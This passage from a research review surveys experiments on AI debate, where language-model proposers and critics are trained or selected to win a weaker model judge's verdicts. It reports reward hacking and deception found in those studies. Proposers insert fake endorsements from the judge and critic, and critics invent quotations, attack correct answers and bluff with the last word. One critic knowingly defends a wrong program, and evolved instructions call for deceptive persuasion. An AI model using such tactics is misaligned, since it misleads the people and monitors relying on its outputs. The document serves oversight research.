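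In this problem, a token starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long. It moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the average number of moves this takes. The proposer used a formula that matched the sample answer but was wrong in general. In one critique, the critic tested two arms of one step each, calculated an average of 6 moves and found that the formula also gave 6. The judge's score for the program after this critique was 0.59. In another, the critic calculated an average of 4 for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the score fell to 0.

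The correct average is 5, because the token reaches one end in one move and needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The program was wrong and the second critique led to the right verdict, but the number that persuaded the judge was also wrong. A critic could have made the same mistaken calculation about a program that correctly gave 5. A judge limited to one word had no room to work through the calculation, so a precise figure may have been convincing whether or not it was right.

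On another programming problem, even the strongest critic failed to find a working counterexample, and selecting more persuasive critiques lowered the proposer's accuracy. The published critique presents an input under the bold label "Concrete failing case", but the program handles that input correctly.

The debaters had no hidden reasoning, a simplification that may have affected these results. Without it, critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment thinks this made the judge suspicious of valid objections. Hidden reasoning could let a critic leave out its false starts, but it could also help the critic polish a bluff.

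The other simplification was that the judge gave a one-word verdict. On the programming problems, the researchers also tried letting the judge reason first and averaging eight verdicts. This made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic, but hardly changed the results with critics and rebuttals. These changes gave some protection against unopposed persuasion, but the stronger model's critiques helped more.

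### Tactics that selection would miss

Best-of-N selection can make a speech at most N times as likely, so it may miss a rare trick that training would make common. NYU's Alignment Research Group found two tricks that a debater could use on any question. In one, a debater defending a false answer ended its speech by declaring itself the winner in the format the judge used for its own verdicts. In the other, it began and ended its speech by restating the question with its answer. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points, until the researchers fine-tuned the judge.

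Selection is therefore better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. If ten samples can fool a judge, as on Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, training against the same judge will probably fool it too. But training may still lead to judge hacking when selection reveals none. Arcadia Alignment cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which selection and reinforcement learning produced similar curves of accuracy against win rate, but reinforcement learning went further along the curve. It cautions that the comparison is less straightforward with two players. Training experiments provide some support, since Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that with a weakened judge, a critique improved the proposer's accuracy and a rebuttal improved it further.

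Selecting instructions instead of individual speeches can reveal tactics that work across questions. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short instructions for debaters, grouped into seven families that included logic, flattery and deception. Debaters following these instructions competed in debates about hidden stories, without verified quotations. After each generation, the researchers kept the more successful half of each family and had a language model write variants of those instructions. They did this for 20 generations without changing any model's weights.

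In one run, the logical instructions led most of the time, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. In the published examples, short deceptive instructions such as "You lie" gave way to long ones that called for peripheral cues, telling the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to emphasise an overwhelming consensus among experts. The model writing the variants was instructed to keep them deceptive, so selection alone did not produce this result.

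Reedi and colleagues also report that instructions with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from a run with only ten questions and includes a family of deliberately bad instructions, which would strengthen the correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy were unrelated among the other instructions. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not use persuasion as the only objective, because it can encourage deception.

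The rise in ratings over the generations is also hard to interpret. The instruction "You try to manipulate" kept the same wording for 15 generations, yet its rating rose from 485 to 628. Changes in the opponents or the rating scale may therefore also explain much of the apparent progress of the other instructions.

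## Experiments that train models to win debates

Training can make a debater more likely to reuse a trick that fooled the judge, whereas best-of-N selection can find such a trick but doesn't change the model. Training experiments are therefore the most direct evidence of what debaters learn from verdicts, but only a few teams have run them. In two early experiments, the researchers told debaters which answers to defend and measured the effect on the judge. In two others, from 2026, the proposer chose its own answer, so the researchers could also see whether its answers improved.

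### Debaters that defend assigned answers

The AI company Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, as Radhakrishnan reports in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of the language model Claude 2 read a passage that the judge could not see and wrote one speech for each of two answers. Neither speech could respond to the other. The reward for each speech was the judge's logit for that speech's answer minus its logit for the other answer. A logit is a score that a model converts into a probability. If the judge gave one answer a 75% chance of being right, the speech for that answer earned about 1.1 and the other speech about −1.1.

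Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones. The researchers also trained the judge, using the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that trained on the same questions without reading any speeches stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at using the speeches. But for a given version of the judge, the debaters' skill did not strongly affect accuracy. Accuracy fell more when one debater was more skilled than the other.

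Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and thought that training had taught the debater to find better evidence. The amount it quoted stayed roughly constant.

In a 2024 study, Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed, which makes it easier to see what the debaters contributed. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debater, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then went through two rounds of training on the judge's confidence. Each debater gave two speeches and could answer its opponent in the second. The researchers also trained a consultant in the same way but without an opponent, and tested both on 433 questions.

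| | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after training | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge accuracy | Rose by 4 points | No clear trend |
| Quoted words in its speeches | Rose by 96% | Fell by 70% |
| Correlation between its win rates with two different judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The two win rates are not comparable, because the debater competed against other versions of itself while the consultant only had to convince the judge. The fall in the consultant's quotations was barely significant, but by the end of training, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

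If a trick works equally well for true and false answers, teaching it to both debaters can't make the judge more accurate. The four-point rise in accuracy therefore suggests that the debaters learned something that helped the true side more. This may have been quoting the story, since a true answer usually has better passages to support it. But the researchers measured quoting by counting quoted words, and a genuine quotation can be irrelevant, like the one about having many children in the debate about the missionaries.

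The last row of the table shows whether a model learned to persuade judges in general. Versions of the debater that won more often with the fine-tuned judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o, but the consultant's gains transferred much less reliably. This is good evidence that the consultant learned to exploit one judge's quirks. The results are weaker evidence that the debater didn't exploit its judge, because both judges came from the same company and may share weaknesses.

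The four-point rise in accuracy is small, although Arnesen and colleagues report that it is highly significant (p < 10⁻⁶). A rise of that size on 433 questions would not reach that level if the judge had decided each question once, so the result must depend on many debates about the same questions. It is less certain that the rise would be as large on new questions.

Rebuttal doesn't seem to explain the rise in judge accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of double consultancies, which allow no rebuttal. Averaging two separate consultancies for opposite answers gave 72%, and a single consultancy gave 68%. The judge was also as accurate in debates with one speech per side as in those with two. The opponent may have mattered more during training, when an unsupported assertion competed with a speech that quoted the story.

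Neither experiment shows whether debate makes a model's own answers more truthful. Both models had to defend the false answer half the time, and training rewarded them for doing it well.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the proposer could choose its answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both the proposer and the critic. The questions came from the harder part of MATH, a widely used collection of school competition problems. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or the same Qwen model. Some debates ended after one critique, while in others the proposer replied and the critic then spoke again.

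Wells and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training without a critic, one using the judge's verdict as the reward and the other using the answer key. Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy was highest for training on the answer key, lowest for training on the judge's verdict without a critic, and in between for debate. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could already recognise almost every correct solution.

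At the same time, judge accuracy in the longer debates before the Llama judge dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, including correct ones, in strong, emotive language. Sometimes it first wrote that the solution appeared correct, then called it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

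The proposer could still improve as long as correct solutions won more often than wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a bluffing critic. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at each question and reinforced those that earned more reward than the group's average, so even a proposer that usually lost could learn from the attempts that did better.

These results come from one training run per method, and the team had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than those for the proposer alone. The spurious critiques are harder to dismiss because they appeared with both judges.

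### The DeepMind experiment

The largest test so far is the August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, in which Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to be both proposer and critic. The coat example described the experiment's basic training step. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems on its own. The debater solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

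The table shows the highest accuracy that the proposer reached on problems it had not trained on.

| What determined the reward | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the peak with debate is higher than the peak without it, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits, and one had different instructions for the critic.

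More importantly, when the proposer trained without a critic, its reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked, even as its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would reach the 72.6% accuracy of the run without a critic only if they happened to stop training at the right moment.

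Slower training may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so with the lower learning rate it had less opportunity per step to learn to fool the judge.

A further test makes it less likely that slow learning explains the whole effect. The researchers had proposers and critics from different stages of training compete against each other. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, so accuracy seems to have stayed high because learning had levelled off, not just because it was slow. A one-player run at the same reduced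 learning rate would separate the two explanations more clearly.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

The proposer in the one-player runs learned to write the judge's opinion into its own solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and by 60% almost all did. It also took mathematical shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

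In one published example, the task is to count the possible orders in which a secretary could type the letters left for the afternoon. The boss puts nine numbered letters on the secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished. The proposer reasoned that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and that each of letters 1 to 7 either remains on the pile or doesn't, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible orders.

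That last assumption is wrong. Letter 9 could already be finished, or it could arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 could go in any of k + 1 places in the afternoon's order, or it could have been finished before lunch, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding up k + 2 over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

After its calculation, the proposer wrote imaginary comments in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the solution "Simple & correct." It then repeated that it was confident and deserved the reward. The real judge retraced the argument, never questioned when letter 9 arrived, and accepted the answer 128. The imaginary comments are purely a peripheral cue, since the proposer could have added them to any answer. A real critic could have pointed out in one sentence that letter 9 might arrive later.

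The judge's written evaluations also shrank during these runs, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the solutions must have prompted the shorter evaluations. The verdicts also became less accurate, so the evaluations probably didn't shrink just because the solutions were clearer. This suggests that a model can learn to write in a way that reduces a judge's elaboration, as rhetorical questions did with attentive listeners.

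The proposer did not develop the same habits when it faced a critic, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge worked carefully through both the solution and the critique.

### Why tricks spread faster than skills

Comparing the model's performance on training problems and held-out ones helps explain why judge hacking develops so readily. When the answer key determined the reward, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the judge determined the reward. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, the gap widened a great deal with the answer key but only a little with the judge.

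They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve mathematics. A model can attach an imaginary endorsement to any solution, but a method for counting typing orders may not help it with the next problem. In the toy model, training favours the feature that wins more relative to the effort of producing it. These results also indicate that a cue learned on a few questions can raise rewards on many others, so a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model answers the rest.

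Two methods that did not use a critic failed to stop the proposer from hacking the judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. This was meant to help it spot a wrong solution by comparing it with a correct one, but the proposer learned to hack this judge faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the proposer had to write short, numbered steps for the judge to check in turn. The proposer's accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort that would have gone into the mathematics.

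### What the critic learned

In most runs, the critic's instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The same behaviour developed in the run whose instructions instead told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

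The reward made almost any objection better than a concession. The critic received nothing if all eight of the judge's verdicts favoured the proposer, but 0.125 if an objection changed one verdict. So the critic learned to object to ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few verdicts but rarely a majority.

The critic also learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. One task was to find the smallest possible product of two related sums. The proposer showed that one sum could not be below about 3.62, assumed that it could equal 3.62, and calculated a minimum of about 15.86. The critic replied that no three positive numbers could produce that sum. The judge did its own calculation, agreed, and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97,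 so close to the proposer's answer that a judge who only considered whether the answer looked reasonable would have had little reason to doubt it.

In another example, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic falsely claimed to find a contradiction in how the solution handled a term equal to zero. The judge reworked that case, found that the proposer had handled it correctly, and accepted the solution. In both examples the judge reached the right verdict by checking the disputed step, which is how Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work.

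### Word limits

These debates stayed balanced only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in their post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed during training. The researchers had already told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions, but these instructions did not prevent the problem.

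Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias towards long texts. Length may also help for a less superficial reason. A long critique can allege more flaws, and the judge has to reject every one before accepting the solution.

The critic also has the advantage of speaking second, so it can adapt its critique to the solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any critique. In their post, Kenton and colleagues see this as partly a benefit, because it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. But once the critic wins regardless of the answer, training no longer rewards the proposer for being correct.

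The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They stated the limit in the instructions and reduced the reward by an amount that grew with the number of extra words. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly with all three limits, and the proposer reached similar peak accuracy. With 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The runs don't show how far beyond 150 words developers could go before training breaks down.

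Losing explanations could hurt mainly honest critics, since saying that a step is wrong takes one sentence, while showing why may take a page. Kenton and colleagues therefore want better ways to balance the game. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

### Weaker judges and the last word

To test whether debate helps more when the judge is less able to solve the problem, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic kept the verdicts informative for longer, and letting the proposer answer the critique helped further. With this rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic. In preliminary runs with the standard judge,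 a rebuttal made no difference.

The weakened judge's verdicts still started out less accurate, but with a rebuttal they deteriorated at about the same rate as the standard judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the proposer's accuracy may depend more on how fast a judge deteriorates than on how good the judge is at the start, though a poor judge also slows learning.

The debaters' tactics were much worse than you would expect from these accuracy figures. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying errors. The proposer replied in the same style and made accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read both sides than when the critic had the last word.

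This fits the toy model, in which equal cues cancel out and content has more influence. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the judge learned from the rebuttal which of the critic's claims were false. In one of the published debates, the critic only urged the judge to examine a derivative, and the proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct. The judge, which had no room for a long calculation, accepted the solution. The answer was right, but a proposer with a wrong derivative could have written much the same reply.

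The two 2026 experiments differed in which player spoke last. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic spoke last and used its final turn to make accusations that nobody could answer. The proposer spoke last in the DeepMind debates that included a rebuttal. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the models, problems and judges also differed. Wells and colleagues have considered making both players submit their final statements simultaneously, or penalising a critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

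### Training critics to tell the truth

An alternative is to reward the critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic, using the answer key they had kept out of training in the main experiment. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, even on new problems, when they rewarded it for doing so. But its reward increased only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

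The critic could therefore recognise wrong answers but had difficulty turning this knowledge into verdicts. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade. The task was also harder than the critic's usual one, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The debate's rules may have contributed, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Exposing a flaw therefore doesn't show that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the whole problem itself. This removes some of the advantage that Irving and colleagues had claimed for debate, that it narrows a large dispute to one small step. A rule that rejected any solution with a serious flaw would make the judge's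 task easier, but it would also reject some correct answers.

This slow progress could make developers doubt that training the critic is worthwhile. Arcadia Alignment had found with best-of-N selection that having a critic helped but that making it more persuasive added little. In runs at DeepMind, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic at all, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two must be trained together. Both findings may be right, because selection searches much less widely than training. An ordinary critic could be enough against a proposer that has barely begun to exploit the judge, but not after training has taught the proposer new ways to do so. But the DeepMind runs were preliminary, and the frozen critics may have differed from the trained one in other ways.

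### The dispute over saturated tasks

In 2026, Wells and colleagues saw judge hacking get worse during debate training, while Kenton and colleagues presented debate as a way to reduce it. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation, meaning that a model already does so well on a task that it has little left to learn. They argue that the Qwen model had largely saturated the MATH problems at the start, both at solving them and at judging solutions. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

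Saturation could plausibly encourage bluffing. Suppose a proposer answers 95 of 100 problems correctly. With an accurate judge, a perfectly honest critic wins only five debates, so nearly all the additional wins available to the critic come from attacking correct answers. If the proposer answers only 70 correctly, the critic can win 30 honestly and has much more to gain from learning to find real errors.

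But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critics also came to dominate the game on harder problems when they had no word limit. With the weakened judge, they relied on bluffs even with the limit. The experiments suggest that critics turn to superficial cues when the judge is weak or when they can write at length, and saturated problems may make this worse. The two teams also measured hacking against different baselines. Training without a critic ruined the proposer's accuracy in the DeepMind experiment, so there was a decline for debate to prevent, whereas accuracy without a critic was still rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Running the Wells protocol on harder problems, with and without a word limit, would show how much saturation and the lack of a limit each contribute to hacking.

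### Whether a lying critic matters

Both teams care most about the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a lying critic as long as that answer improves. The best evidence for this comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues told the players to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake that made its answer wrong. At first it obeyed, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems as well as an ordinary proposer, because correct answers earned more reward. In other runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. This critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, the judge believed many of them, and the verdicts were less accurate. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

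Kenton and colleagues point out that these were mild tests, because a model that follows a misleading instruction is easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive. A one-player proposer given the same instruction also recovered its accuracy before it began to hack the judge, so the recovery shows the effect of the judge's reward more than any effect specific to debate.

The critic's behaviour also matters because the same weights learn both roles, so rewarding the critic for invented quotations trains the model that developers will deploy. In their post, Kenton and colleagues say that their main reason for using debate is to stop a model that gets away with cheating during training from becoming more generally misaligned. Rewarding a critic for lying could cause that same problem. Separate weights would avoid this but would double the memory needed for the models. The accuracy of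 the proposer's mathematics doesn't show whether the critic's habits affect its behaviour elsewhere.

The critic's honesty would matter even more if developers also used debates to monitor a deployed model. The post suggests training models for debate and then occasionally running full debates to catch undesirable behaviour. A critic that had learned to condemn everything would produce many false alarms. The two players might also already be misaligned enough to work together to fool the judge.

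Mathematics is a favourable subject for the argument that only the first answer matters, because even a weak judge can check some steps. Persuasive mistakes may be much harder to tell from good reasoning when the judge must decide whether a summary is fair or a research plan is wise. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on such tasks with small models and using a stronger model in place of an answer key. But the stronger model might share some of the judge's preferences, and a proposer that had only learned to satisfy those preferences would then appear to have improved.

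## Measurements of whether judges check what they are told

A judge that repeats a reliable critic's opinion will be as accurate as the critic, and you can't tell from its verdicts alone that it checked nothing. This matters once training rewards the critic for bluffing, because only a judge that checks the critic's claims will notice.

### Ways to measure elaboration

A language-model judge usually writes some reasoning before its verdict, so researchers can look there for signs of elaboration. The simplest sign is length, which was informative in the DeepMind experiment, where the judge's evaluations got shorter as its verdicts got worse. But a long evaluation can also just restate claims.

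The *verification rate* is the share of verdicts in which the judge checks a claim by its own reasoning instead of repeating what it was told. In the coat example, a judge that writes "a quarter of 100 is 25, which leaves 75" has checked the critic's claim, while one that writes "the critic correctly points out that the two percentages don't cancel" has only repeated it, though both reach the right verdict.

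A third measure is how much less accurate the judge becomes when the critic is wrong. A judge that checks claims should catch some of the critic's mistakes. This measure doesn't require interpreting the judge's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured verification rates to explain why debate helps some judges and not others. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

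The critic could agree with the proposer, and the researchers didn't train any of the models. One commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The results therefore show more about how judges use a second opinion than about how they handle an adversarial critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, the F1 score is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, b the number of wrong answers it accepts, and c the number of correct answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for correct answers, so it penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 60.8% of answers were correct, such a judge would be 60.8% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of 0.378.

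One point in the table is 0.01 of macro-F1. The critic's lead is its score minus the score of a judge who reads only the proposed answer. It can be calculated from the published error counts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Critic's lead | Verification rate, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +20 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +18 | 88% → 91% |
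| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, though the experiment could have missed true gains of 3 to 5 points. In shorter debates, where the judge read only the critic's opening statement, the verification rates were 97% to 100% in the first three pairings and 16% and 25% in the last two. Rebuttals added almost nothing for the first three judges, since the shorter debates helped them about as much as full debates did.

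Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The Gemini judge wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of consultancy verdicts and 8.3% of debate verdicts, and it did not reject more correct answers. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or the judge gains nothing by listening. The judge must also check the critic's opinion instead of summarising it as testimony. Being better at checking answers than at producing them was not enough, because the debater had this advantage in all five pairings and debate did not help in every one.

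### Why the two conditions are hard to separate

Both conditions hold in the first three pairings and fail in the last two, so either one alone could explain the results. General ability might also explain them, since the two judges that didn't benefit are small models. To separate the conditions, researchers would need to pair a judge that rarely checks anything with a much better critic, and a careful judge with a critic no better than itself.

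A test by Elasky and colleagues provides some further evidence for the first condition. When they gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, the critic's lead fell from about 20 points to 6, and debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one in consultancy (0.805 vs. 0.692) but hardly any better in debate (0.837 vs. 0.833), as you would expect if the critic had been making up for the first judge's weakness.

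The evidence for the second condition is less convincing. When the gpt-oss judge read a critic's arguments, its verification rate fell by 51 percentage points, yet its macro-F1 was about the same as in consultancy (0.787 and 0.777). Either the critic's opinion helped about as much as the checking it replaced, or the checking had helped little. The verification rates also cover only correct verdicts. A single language model, Claude Opus, assigned the rates without a human check, and it reviewed only 51 to 89 verdicts per format for the programming problems.

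*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later analysis by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, raises a more serious doubt. They compared each programming judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it classified correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Debater and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
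| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The largest drop was in the first pairing, whose judge had appeared to check 98% of its correct debate verdicts. Elasky and colleagues now think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's ability and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". But the questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder, so the judge would have done worse on them anyway, and the judge and critic belong to the same family and may share blind spots. Even so, a judge can evidently appear to check and still accept most of the critic's mistakes.

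On the mathematics problems that the update also added, the gpt-oss judge did score higher with debate (0.746) than with consultancy (0.682). But it did just as well when it read only the proposed answer (0.750). Debate therefore beat consultancy only because the consultant's defence of its answer had lowered the judge's score.

### A transcript in which debate helped

One of the programming problems involves a tree, a branching diagram in which every point except the root hangs from another. Each point and everything below it form a branch, whose size is the number of points in it. The program must build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to a given number s, or print "No" if this is impossible. With three points, the sizes add up to 5 if two points hang from the root (3 + 1 + 1) and to 6 if the points form a chain (3 + 2 + 1). The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's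 program rejected only sums below n, so it was wrong for sums from n to 2n − 2.

The critic endorsed the program, but its speech included reasoning that it should have kept private. In that reasoning, it worked out the correct minimum, noticed that the program might fail, and decided to defend it anyway because its instructions told it not to change its position. The Qwen3.5-35B judge then devised its own test, with n = 3 and s = 3, traced the program line by line, and found that it would print "Yes" and a tree whose sizes add up to 5. The judge rejected both the program and the critic's endorsement.

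This is real verification, but the judge probably knew where to look because of the critic's slip, since it mentions the critic's doubts about a similar input in its evaluation. Something similar happened in the published debate between the Opus models. The critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input grid, but dismissed this as a possible objection and agreed with the answer. The judge found that each of the five example grids contained only one copy and rejected the answer.

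In both debates, the critic gave the wrong verdict but helped the judge by mentioning a doubt that it then abandoned. A critic trained to defend its stated position would learn not to mention such doubts.

### A transcript in which debate did not help

The other problem is to find how many grid points to block so that no path leads from inside a circle of radius n to the outside. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for radii of 1, 2 and 3. The proposer's program rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which matches all three samples. But the correct formula is 4⌊n√2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a radius of 10, the correct answer is 56, but the program prints 64.

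The critic correctly said that the program was wrong but gave a false reason, claiming that it simply multiplied the radius by four and would therefore print 12 for a radius of 3. The gpt-oss-20B judge rejected this claim, but then accepted the program with 99% confidence on the basis of a table of five tests. The judge had calculated the expected answers with the program's own formula, so the tests could not reveal an error in that formula. For a radius of 10, for example, it gave 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer.

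The judge checked the critic's claim and correctly rejected it. Its mistake was to treat a bad objection as evidence that the program was correct, and to test the program against itself. A false claim can therefore hurt the critic's case even when the critic's conclusion is right.

The summaries of these two debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* don't match the full transcripts. One describes the critic as openly objecting to the tree program. According to the other, the judge imagined a special case for a radius of zero, but the program does contain one. The summaries and the verification rates draw on the same reviews by Claude Opus, which is another reason to treat the rates as rough.

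### Whether more reasoning makes judges harder to sway

If judges rely on superficial cues because they think too little, reasoning at greater length should reduce that reliance. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this by having three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two replies, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on difficult conversations. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 52% to 70% on reasoning tasks but barely improved on difficult conversations and safety questions, where it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

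Jayarao and colleagues also added cues to 1,000 of these comparisons and recorded how often the largest model kept its verdict. When they padded the worse reply, the model kept its verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. When they claimed that 90% of people preferred one reply, it kept its verdict 87% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it.

Much of this improvement may come from the judge being more consistent in general, rather than more resistant to the cues. The researchers also tested the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. On the same two kinds of task as the padding test, this changed 16% of verdicts without reasoning and 7% with it. Compared with this rough baseline, padding changed about 10 more verdicts per 100 without reasoning and about 9 more with it. So reasoning made the judge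 more accurate and more consistent, but it's not clear that it much reduced the effect of length in particular.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Adding a false claim to preference questions that most people favoured the worse answer lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 21 for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning helped within this family, although Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were no more robust on these questions. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost only 7 points. Claimed majorities had much less influence on the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

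When the researchers attached a false appeal to authority to a wrong answer on factual questions, R1's accuracy fell by 3 points in mathematics and 17 in history. In one chemistry transcript, R1 first reached the correct answer, then expressed doubt and switched to the answer attributed to the cited source. A version of Llama trained on R1's reasoning lost more accuracy on average than the original Llama.

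Wang and colleagues also found a weakness particular to reasoning models. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made the models more likely to choose the later one. Text that looks like careful thought can act as a peripheral cue, and a debater could add such a phrase to any speech.

A broader comparison, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), likewise found that reasoning models were less susceptible to many biases than models that don't reason. But length, order and attractive presentation still strongly influenced judges of all kinds.

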